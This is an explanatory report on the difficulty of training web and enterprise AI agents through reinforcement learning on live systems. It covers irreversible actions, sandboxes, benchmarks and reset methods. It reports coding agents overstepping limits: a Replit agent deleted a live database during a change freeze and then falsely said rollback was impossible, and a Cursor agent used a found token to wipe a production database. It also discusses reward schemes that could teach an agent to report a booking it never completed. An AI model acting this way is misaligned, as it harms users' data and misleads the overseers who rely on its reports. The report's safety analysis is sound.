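Amazon's main argument is that a business should be able to choose its partners. On the day it filed the new complaint, Amazon was also blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Amazon compared such agents to food delivery apps, which it said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also complained that Muse didn't identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and bypassed the personalised parts of the shop. Meta had already said Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, which it keeps in secure storage.

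Developers reply that customers who are allowed to visit a shop should be free to choose the tool they use to do it. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details. It also said that Amazon was more interested in showing advertisements than in making shopping easier, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argued that letting website owners police the tools people use to reach their sites would harm competition and discourage useful products. Amazon also has a commercial interest, since it makes its own shopping agents, including one that buys from other retailers.

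The appeals court found Amazon's claims of harm weak on the evidence before it. Amazon's expert described several security risks, but only one example involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Amazon's argument that the assistant might choose worse products or prices also seemed too abstract to justify a ban.

Both sides were arguing about agents that shop for customers. The owner has a stronger case against developers who use the site for training, because no customer has asked for the visits and practice runs use the site's servers without bringing it genuine sales.

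### How agents can identify themselves

The Perplexity case centred on identification. Amazon wanted Perplexity to make Comet's user-agent string show when the assistant was active, and Perplexity chose not to. Its reluctance is understandable because the string would also have let Amazon block the assistant. When sites use identification mainly to refuse agents, developers who identify their agents honestly are at a disadvantage.

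A user-agent string is also weak evidence, because any program can send any text. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces this unsupported statement with a digital signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a known web address.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign its requests to a site. Each signature is valid for a short time.
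3. The site, or a security company acting for it, uses the published key to check the signature.
4. The site decides whether to admit that operator, refuse it or limit its rate.

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, began recognising "signed agents" in August 2025. The first group included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Browserbase, the hosted browser that Pandya and colleagues used in their comparison.

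A valid signature shows who operates an agent and makes that operator hard to impersonate. It doesn't prove that the agent will behave well or that the site has agreed to the visit, and it doesn't show whether the agent is doing a task for a customer or training. An operator could use separate keys for the two purposes, which would let a site admit one and refuse the other, but the site would have to trust the operator to use them honestly.

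### Could sites simply choose to admit agents?

Blocking is a policy, so sites could change it. Some have already made agreements with developers. When OpenAI launched its browser agent Operator in January 2025, it worked with companies including DoorDash, Instacart and Uber. In September 2025 it began letting ChatGPT users buy from Etsy sellers. Even Amazon may work with outside agents in future. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes signs of this, including a job advertisement for someone with experience in "agentic commerce".

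However, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (September 2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) leaves open whether large platforms will agree on rules for agents and how they will share the money.

Agreements about shopping may not help much with training, though. The Etsy arrangement uses a programming interface built for purchases, so the agent doesn't have to operate the shop's pages. It can complete an order without getting any practice at using a calendar or a menu. And where an agreement does cover the ordinary website, the site has much less reason to welcome practice runs than errands:

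| | Customer's errand | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the visit | A customer | The developer |
| Attempts at the same task | Usually one | Eight or more |
| Likely benefit to the site | A sale or an interested shopper | None, unless the developer pays |
| Possible cost to the site | Lost advertising | Heavy traffic and unwanted orders |

A developer could pay for access, and a site might agree to a limited number of visits at quiet times. This could work for a few important sites, especially if the tasks only involve reading. It would be much harder for the 136 websites in Online-Mind2Web, because the developer might need a separate agreement with each owner.

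Full permission to use a site would mainly help with the volume of attempts, one of the five requirements that Pandya and colleagues list. The site would still change between attempts, and its database would remain hidden unless the owner agreed to share the results. The owner could instead offer a separate test version with invented customers and orders, as many payment companies do for programmers. The developer could then practise without touching the live site, and the owner could reset the records after each attempt.

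## Actions that cannot be undone

An agent that practises on a live website can change real records. Most of its actions are harmless, because searching, sorting and opening listings leave the site's records unchanged. Write actions, such as a purchase, a message or a deletion, are dangerous because they change stored records or affect other people.

### Four grades of action

Some write actions are much easier to take back than others. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort the actions of AI agents into four grades:

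1. Reading changes nothing, so an agent that looks up a price leaves nothing to undo.
2. A reversible change has an exact opposite, such as switching a setting on and then off again.
3. A compensable change has no exact opposite, but a further step can make the outcome acceptable, such as a refund, an apology or a cancellation with a fee.
4. A final change has no remedy, or only one that costs too much. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

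Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for an exact reversal. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change. Everyday examples show how much depends on the details:

| Action | Grade | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft | Reversible | The site keeps the earlier version, and nobody else sees the draft |
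| Booking a room, then cancelling for a fee | Compensable | The room is free again, but the fee is lost |
| Sending a message that the recipient reads | Compensable or final | Whether a correction is enough |
| Deleting a record that has a backup | Reversible or compensable | How complete the backup is, and what has changed since |
| Deleting a record that has no backup | Final | There is nothing to restore |

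Researchers disagree about how to classify sent messages. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any deliberate delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can still delete the stored copy. Which classification fits better depends on the message. A correction is usually enough if an email gives the wrong meeting time, but not if it reveals a colleague's salary, because the recipient can't be made to forget it.

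Restoring a backup can erase other people's work when several people use the same records. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a file, followed by a colleague's edit. Restoring the saved file removed the agent's edit, but in all eight tests it also erased the colleague's later work. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. For this reason, even the owner of a booking site couldn't reset the live database between an agent's training attempts. Restoring a copy from an hour ago would remove the agent's booking and every booking customers had made since.

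Unsaved drafts can be lost just as easily. In another test, Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Their Chromium and Firefox setups restored text in a plain box, but their Safari setup did not. All three lost unsaved text in a formatted editor.

Even reading is not always harmless. Opening a message may notify its sender, and a web address can include private data that the request sends to the site. The safety rules that Waghmare and Sufi tested therefore treat opening an unapproved web page as potentially irreversible once the agent has read other data.

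Dangerous actions are hard to list in advance. Waghmare and Sufi provisionally graded 536 software tools that agents use, 62% as having no effect and 21% as irreversible. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the provisional ones, and 67 were more severe.

### Why practice is riskier than ordinary use

In reinforcement learning, an agent needs to make mistakes to learn, so trainers deliberately choose tasks it often fails, while companies use agents for jobs they almost always get right.

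Amazon AGI Lab advises against letting a half-trained agent explore the open web, because an untrained one will "click random buttons, delete data, or buy $5,000 items". A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly rare mistakes add up. Suppose an agent places one unwanted order in every 1,000 attempts:

1. A run of 54,000 attempts, about as many as Yang and colleagues collected, would produce 54 unwanted orders.
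2. At $50 each, these would cost $2,700. At $5,000 each, they would cost $270,000.
3. A safety trial of 1,000 attempts would have a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of producing no unwanted order at all, so the trainer could easily miss the problem.

Even reassuring trial results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Each training update changes the agent's behaviour, so its error rate can change too.

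The calculation counts only accidents. When the task is to make a purchase, every success places an order that nobody wants, so a competent agent would do more damage than a clumsy one. If half of 6,400 attempts to book a room succeeded, the run would make 3,200 real bookings.

The scoring can also encourage damage. Suppose a program checks only whether the agent booked the right room. An attempt that books the right room but also deletes the customer's saved address gets full marks, and training makes all of its actions more likely, including the deletion. Preventing this would require checking the whole account for unwanted changes, which an outsider usually can't do.

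Some of the harm falls on people who have nothing to do with the training. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) cites possible interference with other users as one reason to avoid real sites. For example, a family may be unable to book a room because an agent is holding it for practice.

### What mistakes have cost

Several incidents with deployed agents show how much damage one wrong write action can do. The best-known cases involve coding agents, which mostly send commands instead of clicking through a website. These cases do not show how often a computer-use agent would make such a mistake.

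In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. SFist (2025) reports that Replit later attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination" and confirmed that a backup had restored the database. The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

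A deletion that looked final was therefore recoverable, and the agent's account of the damage was wrong. The opposite mistake is also possible when software offers an "undo" that doesn't undo everything. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through the screen, tries to prevent this by marking in the rollback window which effects a rollback cannot reverse.

Recovery can also have a deadline. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers on its Core plan can return a live database to any point in the previous seven days. If nobody notices a mistake within that time, customers can no longer use this feature to return the database to its state before the mistake.

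A case from April 2026 shows how the same deletion can fall into different grades. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, kept its database with the hosting company Railway. A coding agent made by Cursor tried to fix a problem with login credentials by deleting a storage volume, which contained the live database. In 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the founder says that three months of reservations were lost and complains that the deletion required no confirmation.

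Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send the deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface, which carried it out at once. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another volume deleted that month, a Railway employee described deletions through the programming interface as permanent.

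PocketOS also heard at first that its data was gone, but on 27 April its founder announced that Railway had recovered it, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The website already had this delay, so it can sometimes be safer for an agent to work through the screen.

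In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system and destroyed its database, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"). In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. The show was weeks from release and could not air, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

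Journalists report the dramatic cases, so these stories don't show how often agents make such errors. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, recovery depended on stored data and on people with the right to restore it. A developer who trains an agent on another company's website controls neither that data nor those people.

### Test accounts, payment sandboxes and human approval

The simplest precaution is to give the agent a test account that contains no real customer's data. The agent can then edit a profile, fill a wish list or change settings without harming anyone. With two such accounts, it can practise sending messages between them. But it still takes up real rooms when it makes bookings, and sellers' time when it sends them questions.

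A test account also protects other data only if the agent can't reach that data. The PocketOS agent caused so much damage because the token it found gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The main thing agents can't practice in test accounts is work that involves other people, such as answering a seller's question or resolving a complaint.

Many payment companies provide a sandbox, a test mode in which special card numbers produce an approval or a refusal without charging anyone. The shop's owner has to connect the shop to this mode, and an outsider who enters a test card number in a live shop will normally have the payment refused. Sandboxes are therefore most useful in copies of websites and in test versions that owners provide. Even there, they cover only the payment, so an agent can practise responding to a declined card, but not dealing with a missing parcel or a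 partial refund, unless somebody builds those parts too.

Asking a person to approve risky actions works better when an agent is serving customers than when it is being trained. Waghmare and Sufi applied their safety rules to 1,209 recorded runs in which an agent was doing legitimate work. The rules would have paused the agent for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.57 times per run. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without interruption.

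At the same rate, 54,000 training attempts would produce about 85,000 requests, which would take about 700 hours to answer at 30 seconds each. This is only a rough estimate, because the recorded runs came from one model using programming interfaces instead of a browser.

The bigger difficulty is that the agent gets no safe practice whether the person approves or refuses an action. If the person approves a purchase during training, the developer has bought something nobody wants, and if they refuse, the agent never finds out what happens next. This problem doesn't arise in ordinary use, because the customer wants the purchase and only needs to check that it is the right one.

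People can also approve a request without thinking. Prisma, which makes database tools, used to ask users to confirm with a single "y" before it erased a database. It now refuses the most destructive commands from agents until a person explicitly consents, but it considers this inadequate and argues that agents should be unable to start such actions at all. Prisma has an interest in this argument because it sells a product built on the principle. The principle also suits a database better than a shop, where the risky action is often the purpose of the task.

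### Learning which actions are reversible

Instead of grading every button by hand, a trainer could have the agent learn which actions it can undo. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, proposed a method based on the order of events:

1. Record many attempts and pick pairs of moments from the same attempt.
2. Shuffle each pair and train a network to predict which moment came first.
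3. If the network is almost certain of the order, treat the change between the two moments as hard to reverse.
4. Penalise the agent for making such changes, or reject the action and make the agent choose another.

Reversible changes happen in both directions. A menu can open and then close, or close and then open, but a vase is always intact before it is broken.

Grinsztajn and colleagues also proved that the order in which states occur limits how reversible an action can be. The probability that the agent returns to its original state after an action is at most twice the probability that, when the original state and the new one both occur in an attempt, the original one comes later. If the second probability is 5%, for example, the agent returns to its original state at most 10% of the time.

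This limit applies to the agent as it behaved in the recordings. If it never tried to cancel a booking, booking a room would look irreversible even on a site with free cancellation. The researchers therefore need agents that act with some randomness, so that they sometimes undo an action by chance.

One method uses a neural network to reject actions that it classifies as irreversible. Researchers tested it in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal and permanently spoiled any grass it walked on. With the method, the agent learned to reach the goal without spoiling any grass during its training. But the network had first been trained on the attempts of an unprotected agent that moved at random, so the damage had only moved to an earlier stage. On a shopping site, the random actions at that stage would include placing real orders.

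Irreversible actions can be harder to detect on websites than in the grass world, where spoiled grass visibly turns brown. After a purchase, an agent can return to a homepage that looks exactly as it did before, so a network that receives only screenshots could misclassify the purchase as reversible.

Later methods address other weaknesses. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent learns to recognise when it may be stuck in an irreversible state and asks a person to step in. A person can retrieve an object that a robot has dropped out of reach, but not a message that the recipient has read. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the original method for considering only a short stretch of time and for applying the same cut-off everywhere. It adds a rollback step, which works only in an environment that allows rollback.

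In *PrecogUI* (2026), agents that operate screens try to recover from mistakes by pressing Back, Close or Home, and restart the attempt if this fails. The paper applies this method only to reversible tasks and recommends asking the user to confirm any others.

Even a perfect detector of irreversible actions would not be enough to train an agent to take them when it should. If training penalises every irreversible action, the agent will learn to avoid them, including the purchase that the customer asked for. If a filter blocks those actions instead, the agent never practises them.

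### Stopping before the final click

A trainer can also let the agent do everything except the last step. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) treats submitting a form as a "commit point" that is irreversible by default, because the server has usually stored something once the form is submitted. Until then, the agent can clear a text box or untick an option. In the Lisbon example, the agent could choose the dates, guests and room and fill in the form, and the trainer would end the attempt before the agent pressed "confirm". Some sets of live-web tasks leave out purchases and form submissions altogether.

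Stopping the agent before anything is saved preserves most of the practice in a simple booking, but it works less well when the site saves things along the way. A ticket shop may hold a seat as soon as somebody selects it, and an online document may save every keystroke. Office tasks often require saving work at several points. Suppose an agent needs 30 steps to register a customer and then create an invoice for them, and the registration is saved at step 10. If the trainer stops the agent before that save, it can't practise the other 20 steps, because the invoice needs a customer record that doesn't exist.

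Stopping before submission also makes scoring harder, because the checker has no stored booking to inspect and has to judge the completed form instead. Many problems appear only after submission, when the site rejects a phone number, the bank declines the card or another guest takes the room. An agent can therefore get full marks for a form that would have failed.

If the agent always earns full reward for stopping just before it presses the last button, it may learn that stopping there is the task. In ordinary use it might then fill in the whole form, leave it unsubmitted and tell the customer that the room is booked. Explicitly instructing the agent to stop there during training could reduce this risk, but would not teach it what to do after pressing the button.

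What happens after the final click can matter as much as filling in the form. If the page is slow to respond, an inexperienced agent may press "confirm" again and book two rooms. A better agent would first check the list of bookings or look for a confirmation email. Agents also can't practise the remedies for compensable actions, such as cancelling a booking, unless they complete the action first.

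Recordings of people buying things they want can fill part of the gap. They show the agent what a normal confirmation page looks like and where to find the booking number. But few of them will include a payment that goes through twice or a session that expires halfway through.

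## Company software and internal systems

Office tasks usually involve several programs and several people, and an outside trainer has no login for most of the programs. Pandya and colleagues built their own banking and health-record programs because they could not train on the live ones. Even a company with access to its own systems has no simple way to return them all to an earlier state.

### One invoice, start to finish

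Suppose a supplier emails a company an invoice for €4,800, and an agent in the accounts department has to get it paid:

1. The agent opens the email and reads the invoice.
2. It finds the matching order in the accounting system, enters the invoice and charges it to a department's budget.
3. It asks the department's manager to approve the payment. The manager replies two days later.
4. That night, a scheduled program collects the approved invoices and sends them to the bank, which pays the supplier.

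To run a second attempt from the same starting point, a trainer would have to restore all of this:

| Where | What the first attempt leaves behind | What the second attempt needs |
|---|---|---|
| Email | An opened message and a sent request | The invoice unread, and no request in the manager's inbox |
| Accounting system | A recorded invoice, a closed order and a smaller budget | No invoice, an open order and the full budget |
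| Manager | A decision, and the memory of making it | A manager who has never seen the invoice |
| Overnight program | A completed payment run | The original date and the original queue of payments |
| Bank | €4,800 less in the account | The money back, with no trace of the payment |
| Supplier | €4,800 and a payment notice | A supplier who is still waiting |

The company controls only some of these records. It can delete the invoice from its own accounts, but it can't delete the payment from the bank's records. A refund from the supplier would only add a second entry.

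If the trainer does not undo the first attempt's changes to the accounting system, the second attempt becomes a different task. Accounting programs commonly warn users who enter the same invoice number twice, so a careful agent would stop and report a duplicate. A checker that looks for a new payment would score that correct decision as a failure.

Restoring the programs separately can create a situation that never existed. Suppose the email backup is from 1 a.m., the accounting backup is from 3 a.m., and the agent entered the invoice at 2 a.m. After the trainer restores both, the mailbox contains an unopened invoice that the accounting system has already recorded. To avoid this, the trainer needs a joint snapshot, which copies every program at the same moment. Companies typically buy their email, accounting and banking services from different suppliers, so no single supplier can take one.

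### Hidden rules, job roles and slow colleagues

Companies also add their own fields and forms to the software they buy, and they write business rules, which are automatic instructions to do one thing whenever another happens. These rules can make the effects of an action hard to see and therefore hard to undo.

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT requests and other internal services. The system has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which are longer automated procedures. In one example, a workflow lowers an employee's security clearance once the employee has more than three pieces of equipment. A second workflow then takes away any equipment that requires the higher clearance. An agent that assigns a fourth item can therefore cause the employee to lose another, but the agent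 is told only that the assignment succeeded.

A single action can trigger many other changes. When Gupta and colleagues updated one IT incident, the system logged 88 changes in four tables, most of them new entries used to measure response times. A trainer who restored only the incident would leave the other changes in place.

Permissions also complicate training. A clerk who enters an invoice may see no "approve" button, because many companies want a different person to approve it. For an agent to practise the whole process, the trainer needs a test account for each role and has to restore any permissions that an attempt changes. An agent that trained with an administrator's account could learn steps that a clerk's account would block.

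Some rules aren't in any program. The accounts team may know that one supplier always puts the wrong department on its invoices, or that the finance director wants a phone call before any payment above €10,000. A perfect snapshot of every database would not contain these rules, and a checker based on the databases would not detect when the agent broke them.

Waiting for approvals and overnight jobs slows training even when the records are easy to restore. If every attempt waited two days for a manager's approval, the 50 successive updates in the Microsoft training run would take at least 100 days. Trainers can replace the manager with a program that replies at once, and move a test system's clock forward to trigger the overnight payment run. But if the simulated manager immediately approves everything, the agent gets no practice at sending reminders or answering questions about an invoice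 it processed days earlier.

Scoring is also harder when an action's consequences appear late. If the agent charges the invoice to the wrong budget, the payment may still go through. Nobody may notice the mistake until the accounts close at the end of the month, after the trainer has rewarded the attempt.

### The test copies companies already have

Many companies already have a separate copy of their main systems, where programmers test changes. Salesforce, whose software manages customer records, calls such a copy a sandbox. Its *Sandbox Pricing* lists four kinds, priced as percentages of what the customer spends on other applicable Salesforce products.

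| Sandbox | What it copies from the live system | Space for data | Shortest interval between refreshes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Settings only | 200 MB | 1 day | Included |
| Developer Pro | Settings only | 1 GB | 1 day | 5% |
| Partial Copy | Settings and a sample of records | 5 GB | 5 days | 20% |
| Full Copy | Everything | Same as the live system | 29 days | 30% |

According to Salesforce's documentation, nothing that happens in a sandbox affects the live Salesforce system, so an agent can delete a thousand customer records there without harming anyone. This protection covers only Salesforce, so if the company connects the sandbox to a real bank account or email service, the agent can still send money or messages.

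Refreshing a sandbox is far too slow for reinforcement learning. If each attempt needed a refresh, one Developer sandbox would allow one attempt a day, and the 6,400 attempts in the Microsoft run would take more than 17 years. With one Full Copy sandbox, they would take about 500 years. The refresh itself can take several days, especially for a full copy, according to Gearset's *How to refresh your Salesforce Sandbox environment*.

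Refreshing a sandbox copies the live system as it is at that moment. This suits programmers, who need to test their changes against current data, but even an instant refresh would not reset the sandbox for AI training. A sandbox refreshed in April contains April's customers and prices, so an attempt that started in March can't be repeated from the same point.

ServiceNow's copies, called clones, have the same limitation. *Request a clone* explains that a clone uses the latest daily backup, which can be up to 36 hours old. Companies can copy either all records of incidents and similar tasks or only those from the last 90 days. They can also schedule clones to recur, but may not clone often in practice. Talupula, writing on ServiceNow's community site, reports that some organisations clone once a year, some quarterly and some more frequently.

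By default, a ServiceNow clone omits logs, audit records, notifications and workflow contexts, according to ServiceNow's *Exploring Instance Clone*. A workflow context records how far an automated procedure has got. If a company ran its invoice approvals on ServiceNow, a clone might include a half-approved invoice but lose the procedure that was waiting for the manager's reply. Another article on ServiceNow's community site describes standard scripts that switch off a clone's outgoing email before anyone uses it. This keeps practice messages from reaching real employees, but it also leaves approval requests undelivered unless the trainer sets up a test mailbox.

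### Ways around the slow refresh

Researchers who work on these platforms usually clean up after each attempt instead of ordering a new copy. *SCUBA* (2025), which presents a set of Salesforce tasks that agents do through the screen, describes creating a new test system for every attempt as "prohibitive" at scale. Its researchers therefore compare the system before and after each attempt and undo the differences. For each type of task, Gupta and colleagues wrote a program that finds and deletes the task's data. Both methods are much faster than a refresh, but they work only if the program finds every change, including the dozens that a business rule may have made in other tables.

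A trainer could also avoid resets by creating thousands of similar invoices in one test system and giving each attempt its own. Keeping the attempts from affecting one another is difficult, because invoices charged to the same department draw on the same budget. If the first attempts use up that budget, later ones will fail however well the agent works, so the trainer would need to create separate departments and suppliers too.

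Some business software can run on the trainer's own machines, where it is easy to snapshot. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ServiceNow and on two programs with open-source versions: GitLab, which programmers use to manage code, and ERPNext, which handles accounts, stock and orders. A trainer could practise the invoice task in ERPNext and reset it like any other program in a virtual machine. The agent would then learn ERPNext's screens, which may differ from those of the company's accounting system.

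Company software is easiest to reset for the company that makes it. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026), Nair, Bechard and colleagues, most of whom work at ServiceNow, ran agents' actions on real ServiceNow systems set up for 64 invented companies and recorded the effects of 27,243 actions. For a separate test set, they returned the system to its original data after every example. Resetting company software at this scale is therefore technically possible, at least for one platform at a time and for a team with enough control over it.

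### What tests on company software have found

Early test sets covered small parts of office work. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. WorkArena (2024) had 33 kinds of task in ServiceNow, and its successor, WorkArena++, combined such tasks into 682 longer ones. TheAgentCompany (2024) simulated a software start-up and gave agents 175 tasks that involved a browser, a command line and programming. CRMArena-Pro (2025) had 8,560 Salesforce tasks, generated from only 19 templates. According to Gupta and colleagues, those tasks only required agents to read information, so they didn't test whether an agent could change records safely.

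The newer tests put more weight on changing records correctly. Most of them give the agent programming interfaces instead of a screen, so their scores leave out errors such as clicking the wrong button and measure what remains difficult once an agent can operate the software. Working through the screen causes further failures. Salesforce reports that agents' success rates were significantly lower on SCUBA than on OSWorld, a general test of desktop tasks.

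*EnterpriseOps-Gym* has 1,150 tasks in a simulated company with 164 database tables. In one task, the agent must attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer a solution. Company policy requires the label "suggested" for articles that an automatic search finds, and the customer's address is in a different table. In the published example, the agent chose the wrong label and never found the address. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in March 2026, completed 37.4% of all tasks.

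Malay and colleagues then gave three weaker models an expert-written plan for each task, which raised their success rates by 14 to 35 percentage points. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, went from 3.8% to 37.2% on customer-service tasks. Evidently it could carry out many of the steps but couldn't identify which ones the company's policies required. An agent at work wouldn't get an expert's plan for every task, so these gains show how much there is to learn rather than how much a staff handbook would help.

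Scores have risen since then. Claude Fable 5 ranks first with 51.1% on *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, a version of the test run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Progress looks faster on *AutomationBench*, a test from the automation company Zapier in which agents coordinate several simulated office applications, but its early and recent scores are not comparable. The best models scored below 10% at its launch in April 2026, according to *AutomationBench*, and Gemini 4 Neon now scores 79.3% on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) explains that this second score is the share of objectives completed without breaking any rules, while Zapier's leaderboard uses a different measure.

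Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives when rule violations were ignored, but its score was about 15 points lower when they counted. A checker that tested only whether objectives were completed would miss this difference.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) reports similar errors on a set of 555 customer-service and sales tasks, each started from a fresh reset. In one attempt, an agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. Its reply was correct, and it had taken the required actions in the right order. Only a check of the stored records caught the mistake, because they showed 310 loyalty points instead of 155. In the invoice example, an agent making the same mistake would pay the supplier twice.

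The sixteen AI systems in that test completed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks. Over three runs, the leading model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5%, but it solved only 78.2% of the tasks in all three. A company that processes the same kind of invoice every day would care more about the second figure.

Models had the most trouble with hidden rules. Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 long tasks in which an action could cause a violation the model didn't see. The models reached the goal in 22 to 38% of the tasks, but in only 2 to 8% did they reach it without breaking a constraint. That rose to 14 to 30% when the researchers also showed them a log of every record that changed. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the same models were tested with and without the log, so the improvement comes from seeing the consequences of their actions. A trainer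 who owns a copy of a system can always produce such a log, but producing one on a live company system may require special permission or slow the system down.

### Calendar Gym and the problem of names

In Calendar Gym, a practice environment from the data company Turing, agents had to schedule meetings while seeing only part of other people's calendars. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that they succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave each calendar's exact identifier, but about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

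An identifier is a code that refers to exactly one record, but people rarely use one when they ask for something. They say "put it in the design team's calendar", and the agent has to work out which of several similar calendars they mean and whether it is allowed to change that calendar. Gupta and colleagues found a related weakness on ServiceNow, where 73.5% of errors came from confusing names with identifiers.

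An agent that works through the screen rarely has to type an identifier, but it can still choose the wrong Anna Schmidt from a list. A copy where every supplier has a distinctive name would therefore make the invoice task too easy. To prepare an agent for real accounts, the trainer should include suppliers with nearly identical names, old entries that nobody deleted and requests that leave out a detail.

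### Is a generic copy enough?

Developers can train an agent on a generic copy of an application, with invented data and typical settings, or on a copy of each customer's own system. One argument for generic copies is that an agent could apply general skills at a new company, as people do. An accountant who changes employers already knows how purchase orders work and can learn the new company's approval limits within weeks. Generic copies are also cheaper, since one copy can prepare an agent for many customers, and they contain no confidential records.

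The same action can have different effects in different companies, which is the case for copying each customer's system. Nair and colleagues tested whether a model can learn those effects in advance. They trained models on recorded actions from their invented companies, then had them predict which fields a new action would change. The score is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of changes that were predicted, real or both. If an action changes ten fields and the model predicts ten, six of them correctly, the model scores 6 ÷ 14 = 43%.

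Two trained models scored 82% and 92% on companies generated in the same way as those in the training data. Both fell to about 40% on systems with unfamiliar tables and rules, even though the questions included the relevant rules. The training had improved their scores on these systems by only 1.5 and 3 points. It improved a third model's score by about 10 points.

This result is weaker evidence against generic copies than it looks, because the unfamiliar systems were an unusually hard test. The researchers invented their tables so that models could not rely on anything they had seen before. Real ServiceNow customers usually share many standard tables and differ in what they have added. The high scores on companies of a familiar kind suggest that more of the training would carry over between them. The study also covered only one platform, and it measured predictions rather than whether agents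 completed tasks.

An agent may not need to memorise a company's rules if it can look them up. Nair and colleagues let models search the live system's settings before predicting. GPT-5 scored 10% without any rules, 32% when it searched for them itself and 42% when the researchers supplied them. Training on a generic copy could teach an agent to look up the rules first, if the trainer changes them often enough that memorising them doesn't help. Some smaller models might benefit from such training, because they searched so unreliably that searching hardly improved their scores.

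A model can look up the rules only if its account has permission to read them, and an account with a clerk's permissions may not. Even the full set of rules doesn't always determine the result, because when two rules set the same field to different values, the result can depend on which runs first. Models made more mistakes in these cases, even when given all the rules.

Specialist companies already build copies of Slack, Salesforce, Gmail and other workplace programs for AI labs, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). These companies need to observe how the originals behave, and Kourabi and Patel report that Google has made this harder by tightening its limits on automated data collection from products such as Gmail. They expect Google, Microsoft and others to restrict outside access as far as competition law allows. Google doesn't need copies of Gmail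 or Google Docs because it owns the originals, although Kourabi and Patel think internal politics may delay its use of them for training.

A company may want an outside developer to train an agent on its Salesforce data, but Salesforce controls how often the company can refresh its sandbox and how much data the sandbox can hold. The company also has reason to be cautious about sharing its data, because a model can memorise parts of what it is trained on. If a developer trained one model on several customers' records, the model might reveal one customer's prices or salaries to another.

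A Developer sandbox could be a compromise, because it copies a company's settings without its customer records. A trainer could fill it with invented customers and let the agent practise under the company's real approval rules. However, only 200 MB of data would fit. The settings can also be sensitive, for example if they show how large a discount a salesperson may offer. The sandbox also wouldn't include unwritten preferences, such as the finance director's wish for a phone call. The agent would have to ask a colleague about these, or somebody would have to write them down.

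## Training on live websites without a reset

An outsider can't return a live website to an earlier state, but two teams published results in 2026 from training agents on live sites. The training raised success rates by about 17 and 20 percentage points. Both teams used tasks that leave almost nothing to undo, which explains much of their success.

### How robots practise without resets

Robotics researchers faced this problem first, because objects stay where a robot leaves them. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot learning to close a door. Once the robot succeeds, somebody has to open the door before it can try again. If the robot also learns to open the door, it can practise alone.

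Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, built a training method on this idea:

1. One policy, a learned rule for choosing actions, attempts the task.
2. A second policy tries to return the robot and the objects to where they started.
3. Before each action in the task, the method estimates how well the second policy could recover from it. If the estimate is too low, it cancels the action and the second policy takes over.
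4. If the second policy fails several times in a row, a person resets the scene.

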